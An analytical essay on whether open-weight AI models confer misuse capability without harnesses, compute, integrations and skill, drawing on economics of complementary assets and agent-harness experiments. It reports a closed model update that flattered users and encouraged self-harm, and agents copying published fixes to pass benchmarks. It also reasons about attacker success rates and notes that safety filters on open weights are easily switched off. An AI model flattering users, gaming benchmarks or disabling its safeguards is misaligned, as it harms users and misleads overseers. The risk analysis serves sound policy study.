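# Whether open model weights confer capability without the surrounding scaffolding

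## What an open-weight release contains and what running it requires

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and they determine how it responds to user input. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service its developer controls, such as a chat website or an API (an interface through which other programs send requests). Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi are families of open-weight models, while ChatGPT runs on closed models.

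Anyone, including a criminal, can download an open-weight model, and nobody can recall the copies. A common response is that the weights are only a file of numbers, which does nothing until somebody supplies computers to run it, software to direct it and the skill to apply it to a task. If that is right, a release may be less dangerous than it looks, and controls might do more good if they targeted computing power, tools or laboratory materials. If it is right only for some people and some kinds of harm, the developer's decision to publish still matters a great deal.

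### What is in the download

On 4 November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), and uses about 104 billion of them in each calculation. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, offers the weight files, custom code for the architecture (how the numbers fit together into a working network), the company's own licence, and a few commands for loading the model into free serving software.

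Licences of this kind may forbid certain uses. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out that such terms are hard to enforce and easy for a malicious user to ignore. Their definition of an open model requires the developer to publish only the weights, not the data, code or anything else.

Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights. Most so-called open models don't meet that standard. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes the account of its training data requested by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open source.

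The omission of training data matters less for misuse, because people need the data to rebuild a model or trace the source of its biases, but not to use the model.

An open-weight release also lacks two things that directly affect misuse. The first is the product that a closed developer builds around its model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and software that screens content. A downloader has to find or build the useful parts of such a system, which makes misuse harder. The second is supervision, and its absence makes misuse easier. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that a developer can publish filters with the weights, but that any user can trivially switch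 them off and no one can monitor all the copies from one place. In the paper's example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, in April 2025 after outside testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

### From download to finished task

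Suppose a small firm wants Kimi K3.1 Pro to find out why its online shop rejects some customers' cards, and to fix the fault. It first needs the model's *weights*, 2.8 trillion numbers that take up about 5.6 terabytes at the usual 16 bits (two bytes) each. Rounding each number to four bits reduces this to about 1.4 terabytes, which is still far too much for a single consumer graphics card. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), a report for a Chinese technology site, gives these sizes and notes the gap between "downloadable" and "locally runnable".

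Open weights include the effects of *post-training*, the training that follows the first large round on general text and shapes how a model behaves and works on tasks. Moonshot's blog for its Kimi models describes K3.1 Pro as the earlier Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, mostly reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a reward for good results. On Moonshot's own test of long coding jobs, the score rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. To achieve this, Moonshot had to build practice environments, checks on their quality, and software to schedule the training runs. A firm that downloads the weights doesn't need any of these to use the improved model.

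Next the firm needs *inference compute*, the computing power used to run a trained model. It can buy machines, rent them, or pay a hosting company that has already loaded the model. Moonshot's own service charges $2 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $10 per million of output, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum.

At this point the firm has a program that takes in text and returns text, but the program cannot open the shop's error log. For that the firm needs a *harness*, also called scaffolding, which is the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools, memory and checks. The harness sends the model a description of the fault and a list of available tools. The model replies with a text request to read the log, and the harness reads the log and sends back the contents. The model then proposes a change to the code, and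 the harness makes the change, runs a test and reports the result. This repeats until the test passes or someone stops it. A model running in a harness that lets it take many actions in a row towards a goal is an *agent*. An *agent framework* is a ready-made harness that others can download and run with a model of their choice.

A model can be replaced quite easily without changing its harness. *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, a first-hand account from July 2026, describes a developer who kept Claude Code, the coding harness made by the American company Anthropic, with all its settings, and changed only the model. A routing service passed the requests to Kimi K3. K3 felt slow at first, but the developer did not have to write a new harness.

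The harness in turn needs *integrations*, which are connections to outside tools, databases or accounts. For the shop, these are the code repository and the payment provider's records, and somebody has to supply the passwords. *Human skill* is needed to describe the fault well enough to start and to judge whether the repair is sound. The last layer, *physical means*, includes little more than the computers in this job. In a biology project it would include a laboratory, materials and people experienced in lab work.

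### Release and access

Publishing a model determines only whether people may have the files. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this release, or availability, from access, which is whether people can use what is available in practice. It divides access into resourcing (the machines and money to run a component), technical usability (interfaces and the ability to adapt the model) and utility (thin documentation, for example, can make a component less useful for research).

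Their figures cover DeepSeek v3, a leading open model of early 2025. Running it on one's own premises required eight high-end graphics processors, which cost at least $256,000, not including servers. Using the same model through an API cost $1.10 per million output tokens. Many people who can't afford the hardware can afford the API, though they give up some privacy. Kapoor and colleagues observe that a company that specialises in hosting models knows which ones its customers are running, and that a developer might arrange some monitoring with it.

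Access can also widen long after a release without any action by the developer, such as when a hosting company starts offering the model or someone builds an interface that requires no expertise. Solaiman and colleagues cite applications built on image-generating models solely to make fake sexual pictures of real people. Minors have been both users and victims. People with the technical skill could already make such pictures with the underlying models, and the interfaces made this possible for children too.

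### Three claims about the weights

*Misuse uplift* is how much more harm a given person could do with a model than with what they already had. Write H(T) for the harm someone could do with the resources T, counting skills and equipment as well as software. The uplift from a model m is then

H(T + m) − H(T).

It depends on T as much as on m, so the same file can be useless to one person and very useful to another. People arguing about open weights often conflate three claims that this formula helps separate.

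Weights are *necessary* for some uplift if the person could not get it any other way, such as from a closed service, an older open model or an ordinary program. They are *sufficient* if they produce the uplift even for someone who has nothing else in the stack. They are the *scarcest input* if a capable model is what people who might do the harm most often lack and find hardest to get.

People who call weights inert mean that weights aren't enough on their own, which is plainly true of a model like K3.1 Pro. A release can still add a lot, depending on how many people have the other necessary inputs, which economists call complementary assets. Suppose a harmful project requires a capable model, a harness and a rented server, and a thousand ill-intentioned people already have the harness and the server. Publishing the weights equips all thousand. If the project also requires a specialised laboratory,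 which only ten of them have, publication equips at most ten.

A release also changes what is scarce. Once the weights are published, they are easy to copy, so the bottleneck is usually something else. Finding that hardware or skill is the bottleneck after a release therefore doesn't show whether the weights were the bottleneck before it.

### Marginal risk

Uplift concerns one person, but judging a release requires knowing its effect on society as a whole. Kapoor and colleagues call this effect *marginal risk*, meaning the risk a release adds beyond that from what is already available, such as search engines, hacking tools and other models. A model may give large uplift to someone who has only a search engine and still add almost no marginal risk, because an equally good model came out the month before and that person could easily have obtained it.

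The framework by Kapoor and colleagues has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources; describes the risk that exists without open models; describes the existing defences; looks for evidence that open models add to the risk that remains; assesses how easily defenders could adapt; and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. This does not make the studies wrong, as they note, but it means that none of the six could show by itself that open models had increased the danger.

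They then assessed two threats. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because they knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open model, attackers had long had automated tools for the purpose, and defenders could use the same models. That judgment dates from February 2024, before the models and agents of 2026, and may be out of date. They judged the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable. Many of the image models ran on a laptop or even a phone, and once someone had tuned a model for the purpose, using it took far less skill than Photoshop. Nearly everyone already had the rest of the stack, so the weights were close to sufficient.

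The measure depends heavily on the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparison with a closed release of the same model as well as with the status quo, but insist that the analyst then check how good the closed service's safeguards are. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increments accumulate. If each release is compared only with the one before, each can look acceptable while the total risk climbs. Ten releases that each raise a risk by five per cent together raise it by 63 per cent. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a given year, would avoid this problem, but it would attribute to the latest release what earlier ones had already made possible.

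### How far open models trail closed ones

The baseline for marginal risk includes closed models, so it matters how far ahead of open models they are. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report to the US president from an agency of the Commerce Department, found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It recommended that the government track how long capabilities take to reach open models after first appearing in a leading closed model.

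In December 2026, open-weight models were about three months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open model, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, and K3.1 Pro's was 64 days when its weights were released.

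Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Mozilla estimated 4.4 months by fitting data on the length of tasks models can complete, and cites an average of about four months from the research group Epoch AI. Barry estimates a lag of six to seven months on hacking tasks in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

K3.1 Pro's performance also varies widely between benchmarks, which a single score doesn't show. In the same Korean forum post, it nearly matches Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents working at a computer's command line, with 65.7% against 66.4%. The post shows it much further behind on HLE-Diamond, where models answer questions without tools (39.4 against 65.8), and on ProgramBench, where they rebuild whole programs (31.5 against 65.0). 问舟 reports that K3.1 Pro came first among open models and thirteenth overall in Agent Arena,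 a ranking based on more than 17,500 real working sessions with the model.

Comparisons of open and closed models do not always compare weights alone. Mozilla notes that one widely used index scores two of the leading closed models as deployed systems, with fallbacks, so some of the lead it records may come from what the developer has built around the model. All these figures also exclude models that no outsider can use. Raschka acknowledges that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, in which case open models trail the best models in existence by more than three months.

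## Complementary assets, from profiting by an invention to misusing a model

The idea that an invention yields little without other assets to complement it comes from the economics of innovation, where it helped explain why inventors so often lose the profits to imitators. David Teece, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the standard account in a 1986 paper. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, his revision of that paper, uses the CAT scanner as the classic case.

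EMI, a British company that also made records and films, developed the scanner from research by its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield and introduced it in the United States in 1973. The scanner was far more sophisticated than most hospital equipment, so buyers needed training, support and servicing. EMI had none of these, could not easily contract for them and was slow to see how much they mattered. General Electric and Technicare already sold medical equipment and had all three. Once the scanner was on the market, their engineers could work out how it was built and copy its main features. By 1978 EMI had lost the lead to Technicare, which soon lost it to General Electric. Hounsfield shared the Nobel Prize for the invention in October 1979. The collapse of the scanner business that year forced EMI to accept a rescue by Thorn Electrical Industries.

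### Who profits from an invention

Teece explains such outcomes partly by *appropriability*, how well an inventor can keep the gains from an invention. It depends on how easily others can copy the technology and how well the law protects it. Appropriability is tight for the Coca-Cola formula, which the company can keep secret, and loose for the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for planning problems that anyone can use after reading a description. Written knowledge is easier to copy than tacit knowledge, which people pass on mainly by demonstration.

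The other part of the explanation is *complementary assets*, the things an invention needs beside it before it yields results. For a commercial product these are usually manufacturing, marketing and after-sales service. Teece sorts them by how far they and the invention depend on each other:

- *Generic* assets serve many purposes and need no tailoring. A factory for running shoes can use mostly general equipment, apart from the moulds for the soles.
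- *Specialised* assets involve dependence in one direction, either of the asset on the invention or of the invention on the asset.
- *Cospecialised* assets involve dependence in both directions. Mazda's rotary engine needed repair shops equipped for it, and the shops needed the engine.

This is a matter of degree. Container shipping needed special ships and terminals, but the trucks that carried the containers could go back to flatbed work at low cost.

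The distinction matters because anyone can buy or rent a generic asset. A specialised one requires an investment that loses its value if the venture fails, so outside suppliers hesitate to make it, and a firm that already owns the asset has an advantage. When such an asset is in fixed supply, it becomes a bottleneck. If an invention is easy to copy and established firms completely monopolise the bottleneck, Teece thinks all of the profits could go to them. Complementary assets matter little while several designs are still competing, but they become critical once the market has settled on a design and producers begin to compete on price.

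Appropriability is about as weak as it can get for an open-weight release, since the developer publishes what a rival would otherwise have to copy. *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy* (Teece, 2018), which returns to the theory three decades later, discusses deep learning software that was already free to use. A firm that builds on this software can't keep it to itself, so its profit has to come from complements such as large amounts of good data and a distinctive product.

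### Open models and the market for AI

In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2025) apply this theory to the companies that make large AI models. They predict that a few firms will dominate even if outsiders can obtain good models, because those firms control six complementary assets: computing power for training, capacity to run models for customers, safety and governance procedures, benchmarks, non-public training data, and feedback from many users. In early 2024, for example, Meta planned to buy 350,000 graphics processors, worth about $10 billion at retail prices. Even if it had published every model it trained on them, it would still have controlled the machines used to train the next one.

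Their evidence is mostly historical. The patents on formulations of synthetic insulin expired more than two decades ago, yet Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the market through their brands and distribution. The closest thing to an experiment in AI was the leak of Meta's Llama model in March 2023, a week after the company began taking access requests from researchers. Within a month, outside developers had produced a series of variants, and by the end of the year 30% of new language models from start-ups and academic groups were built on Llama or its direct descendants. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that secrecy had failed to contain the technology. Even so, customers adopted the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in large numbers. In MIT Sloan's *Openness, control, and competition in the generative AI marketplace*, Azoulay calls it a myth that open models will bring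 "an entrepreneurial free-for-all".

They did see one hope for a more open market, which was that a "rogue" giant would publish its models to weaken its rivals. Meta was the obvious candidate, but they doubted its commitment would last. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025, since revised) records that Meta introduced Muse Spark in 2026 without downloadable weights.

The prediction of a concentrated market has held up less well. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimates traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models. Closed models from the four leading American laboratories received 64% of that traffic in January 2025 and 23% in July 2026. Their use still grew nearly fortyfold, because total traffic grew much faster. OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, so these figures probably overstate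 the change in the wider market.

Other evidence from Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, fits the theory better. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, shares in two other Chinese laboratories, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, fell by 35.1% and 17.1% over the following days. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but have cloud services and huge customer bases, fell by only 0.7% and 1.3%. Taboga doesn't treat this pattern as proof of cause, because other news was moving markets that week. Within days of the announcement, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand.

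### From profit to misuse

In these terms, a person who misuses an open-weight model is an imitator. A criminal does not have to train the model, just as General Electric did not have to invent the scanner. How much either gains depends on what they already have. The distinction between generic assets, such as a rented server, and specialised ones, such as a purpose-built laboratory, also carries over well.

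The theory fits less well in other respects. Teece asks who profits from an invention, but misuse depends on who can act. EMI's scanners worked, and it lost its market because other firms were selling to the same hospitals. Attackers mostly don't need to compete for customers, so much of what protects an established AI company is no obstacle to a misuser. Of the six assets that Azoulay and colleagues list, training computers, private data and user feedback help a company make its next model, but a misuser can work with the present one. Safety procedures and benchmarks help to win customers. A misuser needs only the sixth asset, the capacity to run the model, and can rent it.

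Taboga's list of what a commercial service adds to a model comes closer to what a misuser needs. It consists of a harness, tools, current information, machines to run everything, and guarantees of reliability and legal responsibility. A misuser can do without the guarantees but may need all the rest. A few firms could therefore continue to dominate the AI market while a great many people gained the means to do harm, so their dominance would be poor evidence that open weights are safe.

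An attacker may also need only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, and the attempts are independent of each other, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

No company could sell an agent that finishes 2.8% of its jobs, but an attacker who ran the same agent against a hundred targets would have about a 94% chance of breaking into at least one, assuming that failed attempts use few resources and don't alert the other targets. This estimate applies much better to automated attacks on computers than to a physical project in which one attempt takes months.

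In Teece's account, a firm that lacks an asset can build it, buy it or contract with its owner. A criminal can also steal it, for example by running a model on hijacked computers or through somebody else's account, and so avoid the investment. But a criminal cannot take an unreliable supplier to court, and has to worry that an unusual purchase will attract attention. Criminals may therefore find generic assets easier to get than honest firms do, and specialised assets harder.

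An attacker also does not compete on price, and price competition is what makes efficient production so important in Teece's account. In Taboga's comparison, Kimi K3 was the slowest of six models, at 32.9 tokens per second compared with 73.4 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Moonshot could lose customers because of this, but speed matters little to an attacker who can leave the model running overnight. Expense still limits how often an attacker can try.

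### Complements and substitutes

Two inputs are *complements* if more of one raises the gain from the other, and *substitutes* if more of one lowers it. Teece credits the idea to the economist Francis Edgeworth and distinguishes six varieties of complementarity. For a model and a harness the basic definition is enough. Let S(w, h) be the chance of completing a task with weights w and harness h. Better weights w′ and a better harness h′ are complements if

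S(w′, h′) − S(w, h′) > S(w′, h) − S(w, h).

The left side is what the better weights add for someone with the better harness, and the right side is what they add for someone without it. If a model and the resources T that a person already has are complements, the misuse uplift from the model grows with T, and if they are substitutes, it shrinks. So the same release can help either well-equipped attackers or poorly equipped ones more.

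In a hypothetical task with ten steps, all of which must succeed, a model completes each step with probability p, independently of the others, so it finishes the task with probability p¹⁰. If a harness detects failed steps and retries each one once, a step fails only if both tries fail, which has probability (1 − p)². The chance of completing a step therefore rises to 1 − (1 − p)².

| Chance of completing one step (p) | Chance of finishing the task, no harness | Chance of finishing the task, with harness |
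|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 38.9% |
| 0.9 | 34.9% | 90.4% |
| 0.99 | 90.4% | 99.9% |

If a new release raises p from 0.5 to 0.7, someone without the harness gains 2.7 percentage points, and someone with it gains 33.3. The weights and the harness are complements in this case, because a weak model has so many chances to fail in ten steps that neither improvement alone raises its success rate much. If the release instead raises p from 0.9 to 0.99, the gain is 55.6 points without the harness and 9.5 with it. They are now substitutes, because the harness had already prevented most of the failures that the better model would have avoided. A retry raises the 0.9 model's success rate to 90.4%, the same as the new release does, which is why that figure appears twice in the table.

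The answer also depends on how one measures success. Going from 0.5 to 0.7 multiplies the chance of finishing by 29 without the harness and by only 7 with it, so the two inputs look like substitutes when compared by ratios. For misuse, percentage points are the better measure, because they show how many more attempts out of a hundred would succeed.

Tests of real agents show some of the same behaviour. On a set of programming tasks, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-4o scored between 23.2% and 38.8% depending on the harness, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. The narrower range is what one would expect if a better model leaves a harness less to correct. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), which covers ten models, each in seven harnesses, on 274 tasks, this pattern depended on the threshold for success. When a score of 0.8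 counted as success, the stronger models' results varied less from one harness to another (a rank correlation of −0.73 between a model's average score and the spread of its results). When only full marks counted, the pattern disappeared (+0.16).

The ten-step example is simpler than any real task, partly because it treats the steps as independent. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, made a similar assumption in proposing that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human, but later concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the usual data, success rates on tasks of different lengths, can't establish how the risk changes during a task, because the tasks differ in difficulty as well as length. Zhao then ran four experiments with two open reasoning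 models, asking for either a certain number of steps or twice as many. In all four, the models did worse on the same early steps when those steps were part of the longer task. A value of p measured on a short test may therefore be too high for a long task.

The example also assumes that a second try is as likely to succeed as the first. Zhao cites an analysis by METR, a group that tests AI agents, in which repeated runs of a task by the same agent all had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. An agent that fails a task once is therefore more likely than average to fail it again. If every failed step failed again, the retry would add nothing and the table's last two columns would be identical. The same problem weakens the calculation about a hundred targets, since a model that fails against one target may fail for the same reason against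 others with the same defence.

Still, correcting errors at each step can work very well when a task divides neatly and the errors are not too alike. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes software that asked a model at least three times for each move in a 20-disk puzzle and chose among the answers by vote. It completed more than a million steps without a mistake, though few real tasks have such clear steps.

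### Why the weights have no fixed share

The share of an agent's improvement that is credited to the weights can depend on whether the better model or the harness is added first. Suppose an attacker moves from the 0.5 model without the harness to the 0.7 model with it. The chance of finishing the task rises from 0.1% to 38.9%, a gain of 38.8 points. If the better model comes first, it adds 2.7 points and the harness then adds 36.1. If the harness comes first, it adds 5.5 points and the better model then adds 33.3. The weights therefore account for 7% of the gain if they come first and 86% if they come last. The pattern reverses for an attacker who moves from the 0.9 model without the harness to the 0.99 model with it, where the weights' share is 85% if they come first and 15% if they come last.

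One could instead ask how much of the gain would disappear if the attacker lacked just one of the improvements. In the first case, the attacker would lose 86% of the gain without the better weights and 93% without the harness. These add up to 179% because most of the gain requires both improvements, so the calculation counts it twice.

Epidemiologists often meet the same problem. A heart attack may need both high blood pressure and high cholesterol, so preventing either would have prevented it. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, notes that the shares of a disease attributed to different causes usually sum to more than 100%, and that assigning a case to one cause rather than another is often arbitrary. Statisticians can make the shares add up, as *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* does by weighting different combinations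 of causes. Averaging the two orders in the ten-step example would likewise give the better model 46% of the gain, but no actual intervention corresponds to that average.

Levine advises asking what intervention is available and what it would change. If good harnesses are already free to download, a developer deciding whether to publish the 0.7 model should look at the 33.3 points it would add for people who have a good harness. The 2.7-point figure would then describe conditions that no longer hold. If the weights are already public but the harness can still be kept from attackers, the relevant figure is the 36.1 points that the harness adds to the better model.

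The security company AISLE says that the system matters more than the model in finding software flaws, but this can be true of the models and systems it compared without being true of others. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) attributes 53%, 68% or 81% of the variation in coding agents' ability to the model, depending on which test runs are included.

### Four tests for a layer

No layer has a fixed share, so it is more useful to ask how much lacking a given layer would hold someone back. Four questions help answer this, drawn from Teece's theory and from its weak points when applied to misuse.

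1. *Is it specific to this use?* Many people already have a generic asset for innocent reasons, and others can get one without explaining why. A harness that repairs an online shop's code is generic in this sense if it can also direct an attack. Fewer people have a specialised asset, and somebody who tries to buy one may reveal the purpose.

2. *Can anyone withhold it?* This takes a supplier who can recognise a suspicious customer and refuse, and a customer who can't simply steal the thing or go elsewhere. A company that runs a model for others can cut off an account. A developer who has published the weights has given up that power for good. With ordinary servers, one provider's refusal achieves little as long as many others offer the same machines.

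3. *What can replace it?* The replacement may come from a different layer. In the ten-step task, a retry makes up for a model that fails ten times as many steps. Someone may also hire a person with the missing skill, or use a closed model in place of an open one. An asset that looks indispensable in one way of doing a task may be unnecessary in another.

4. *What does it cost?* The cost includes time and the risk of discovery as well as money, and the useful figure is the cost of a success, not of an attempt. With the 0.7 model alone, the ten-step task takes about 35 attempts for each success on average. With the harness it takes fewer than three. Someone who cannot afford enough computing power for 35 attempts may be able to afford it for three, so a free harness can make up for a shortage of computing power.

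## The harness: how software around a model turns text into action

A harness carries out the model's requests and returns the results, repeating this short cycle until the task is finished. Experiments that remove or change individual parts of the cycle show which ones an agent can do without.

### One turn of the loop

At the start of a turn, the harness combines standing instructions, the task and a record of earlier turns into one long text. The model was trained on a particular *message format*, with special markers that show where each message begins and who wrote it. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use a format called harmony, which divides the output into separate channels for reasoning, tool requests and the final answer. Software for running models generally uses another format and converts between the two. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) argues that this conversion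 can distort what the model wrote.

The text also contains *tool definitions*, which give each tool's name, purpose and arguments. If a tool the model learned to use is missing from the list, the model may call it anyway. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed a small open model's file and search tools and left it with bash, a program that runs typed commands. Bash can do nearly everything the missing tools did. But in a test of command-line work, 66% of the runs ended after the model called tools that were no longer there, and the average run shrank from 71 turns to 15.

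To use a tool, the model writes a *request* with the tool's name and arguments in a fixed form. Models sometimes get the form wrong, so Mavrin's harness allows up to ten retries. A response can also reach its length limit before the request is complete. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that Claude Code then prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode, an open-source harness, does not. With the open model Qwen3.8-27B, 34 OpenCode runs ended this way, and 33 of them failed.

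The harness then *executes* the request, usually in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where mistakes can't damage the rest of the computer. Small details of this step can greatly affect the results. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports a test of the open-weight model GLM 5.1 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. When the model had to write its code changes as a patch (a list of lines to add and remove), it solved only 19.3% of the tasks, mainly because one wrong line number could make the whole patch unusable. When the model edited the files with tools and other software produced the patch, it solved 71.2%.

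Next, the harness adds the *result* to the record, including any error message. An agent that gets no result can't correct itself. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a task with a limited number of queries. Claude Opus 4.5 used most of them on a script that didn't print the answers, so it learned nothing from those queries.

The record grows every turn, but a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Harnesses therefore *trim the context* by deleting old tool output or asking a model to summarise it. Fan and colleagues ran four open models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems from public code projects. With a 32,000-token window and no trimming, 78.7% of runs overflowed the window, most of them while the model was still looking for the faulty code. With a 128,000-token window, 8.7% did.

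Some harnesses also check the model's work. Fan and colleagues' harness looks for basic errors after each edit to a Python file. Others leave checking to the model. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that runs in which the model tested its code after the last edit had roughly twice the odds of success. Testing may not fully explain the difference, since a model that is close to a solution probably has more reason to test it.

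Finally, the harness *stops or repeats*. It stops when the model gives a final answer or the run reaches a limit on steps, time or money. Stopping too soon can throw away good work. In Arjmandi (2026), *Harness or Model?*, 22 of the 81 runs that hit a 20-minute limit had already produced a correct patch. Continuing can also be wasteful, because failing agents tend to write more. Dan and colleagues found that the median failed run produced between 1.6 and 2 times as much text as the median successful one.

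### Integrations

Suppose the agent repairing the online shop needs an integration with the payment provider to look up a declined payment. A developer adds a payment tool to the list of definitions and writes a short program that turns the model's request into one the provider accepts. The developer also gives that program the shop's access key, preferably stored where the model can't read it. The provider then answers as it would any other request from the shop.

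An integration such as web access can supply information that neither the model nor the rest of the harness has. In early runs by Liu and Han, agents had web access, and those using DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the developers' published fix from GitHub in 71% of runs. Dan and colleagues found that a leading model copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them, so about a third of those successes had depended on the connection. Both teams cut off web access for their main experiments, so their scores describe agents with less information than most users could give them.

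For misuse, the equivalent of GitHub might be a stolen login or a private database. If the task depended on information in that account or database, a better model or loop would not make up for the lack of access.

### Rebuilding the harness for gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. It reported that they solved 62.4% and 60.7% of SWE-bench Verified but did not publish the harness that produced these scores.

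gpt-oss-120b scored only 26% on the public SWE-bench leaderboard. SWE-bench runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, a very small harness whose only tool is bash, to compare them on equal terms. In the logged runs, gpt-oss-120b called a tool named apply_patch 860 times, although the harness had no such tool. Mavrin took this as evidence that OpenAI had trained the model to edit files with apply_patch, and set out to find what other tools it had learned to use.

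Mavrin gave the model 651 passages of reasoning from agent logs, without defining any tools, and recorded which tools it tried to call. Mavrin then used more targeted prompts to work out each tool's arguments. Asking the model directly was less reliable, because it named more than 170 tools, most of them invented. Mavrin kept only those that also appeared in actual calls, which left five: tools to run a command, list a directory, search files, open a file and apply a patch. The search took about 1,900 short queries, not counting validation runs.

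The model's use of tools also depended on where their definitions appeared in the prompt. It did not call the tools reliably when Mavrin put the definitions in the part that OpenAI's documentation recommended. After Mavrin moved them to the opening system message, the model listed a directory in response to 98.6% of exploratory prompts, compared with 29.4% when no tools were defined.

Mavrin then adapted mini-SWE-agent to use these tools and the harmony format. In the new harness, gpt-oss-20b scored 60.4% on SWE-bench Verified with high reasoning effort, against the published 60.7%, and 53.3% with medium effort, against 53.2%. It scored 91.7% on a 2025 mathematics competition, against 90.4%. OpenAI reported 72.1% on the same problems without tools.

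The 26% and 60.4% scores come from different models, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of the new harness. The 26% is the leaderboard score of gpt-oss-120b, which Mavrin did not run in the new harness. Mavrin assumes that the smaller gpt-oss-20b would have scored no higher on the leaderboard. This is plausible, but the size of the improvement has not been measured for either model, nor has the share due to the tools rather than the format. At high effort, Mavrin also restarted runs that overflowed the context window, which gave some tasks more than one try. Mavrin mentions restarts only for high effort, and the medium-effort score matched just as closely.

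Much of the ability OpenAI measured in gpt-oss-120b depended on a suitable harness, since people who ran the model in an unsuitable one got less than half the published score. But keeping the harness private did not prevent the ability from being reproduced, because the weights retained a record of the tools. One person recovered the tools from the weights and ran the rebuilt agent on a single graphics processor.

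Mavrin had help from outside the weights. OpenAI had documented the harmony format, published software for reading it, and made apply_patch available in Codex, its open-source coding harness. Reproducing a model's scores would be harder if its developer published none of this. Even with this help, about eight months passed between the release and the first independent reproduction of the scores.

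### Swapping one good harness for another

The trouble with gpt-oss on the leaderboard was a mismatch between what the model had learned to write and what the harness could parse, rather than the small size of mini-SWE-agent. Its developers call mini-SWE-agent a 100-line agent, and it doesn't trim the context at all, but the open-weight Kimi K3 solved 97.5% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2 with it. That is slightly more than the 96.9% that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved in Codex. Mavrin's own harness was also a modified mini-SWE-agent.

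When a harness suits the model, replacing it with another tends to change little. Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in mini-SWE-agent and two fuller harnesses, Pi and OpenCode. The gap between the best and worst harness was 0.9 percentage points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, the weakest of the three models. But GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved more than 95% of the tasks, which left little room for a difference to appear.

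Liu and Han avoided this ceiling by including 45 problems that human annotators had expected to take more than an hour. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs unchanged. The repeats serve as a control, since an agent may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. Repeating a run changed the outcome of 13% of the hard tasks at the median. Switching harness also changed 13%, while switching model changed 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 36 and 38 of the 45 in every run, whichever harness it used.

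There were exceptions. On a larger set of easier tasks, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, probably because of the cut-off responses. But on the hard tasks, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Liu and Han conclude that a harness difference measured with one model does not apply to another.

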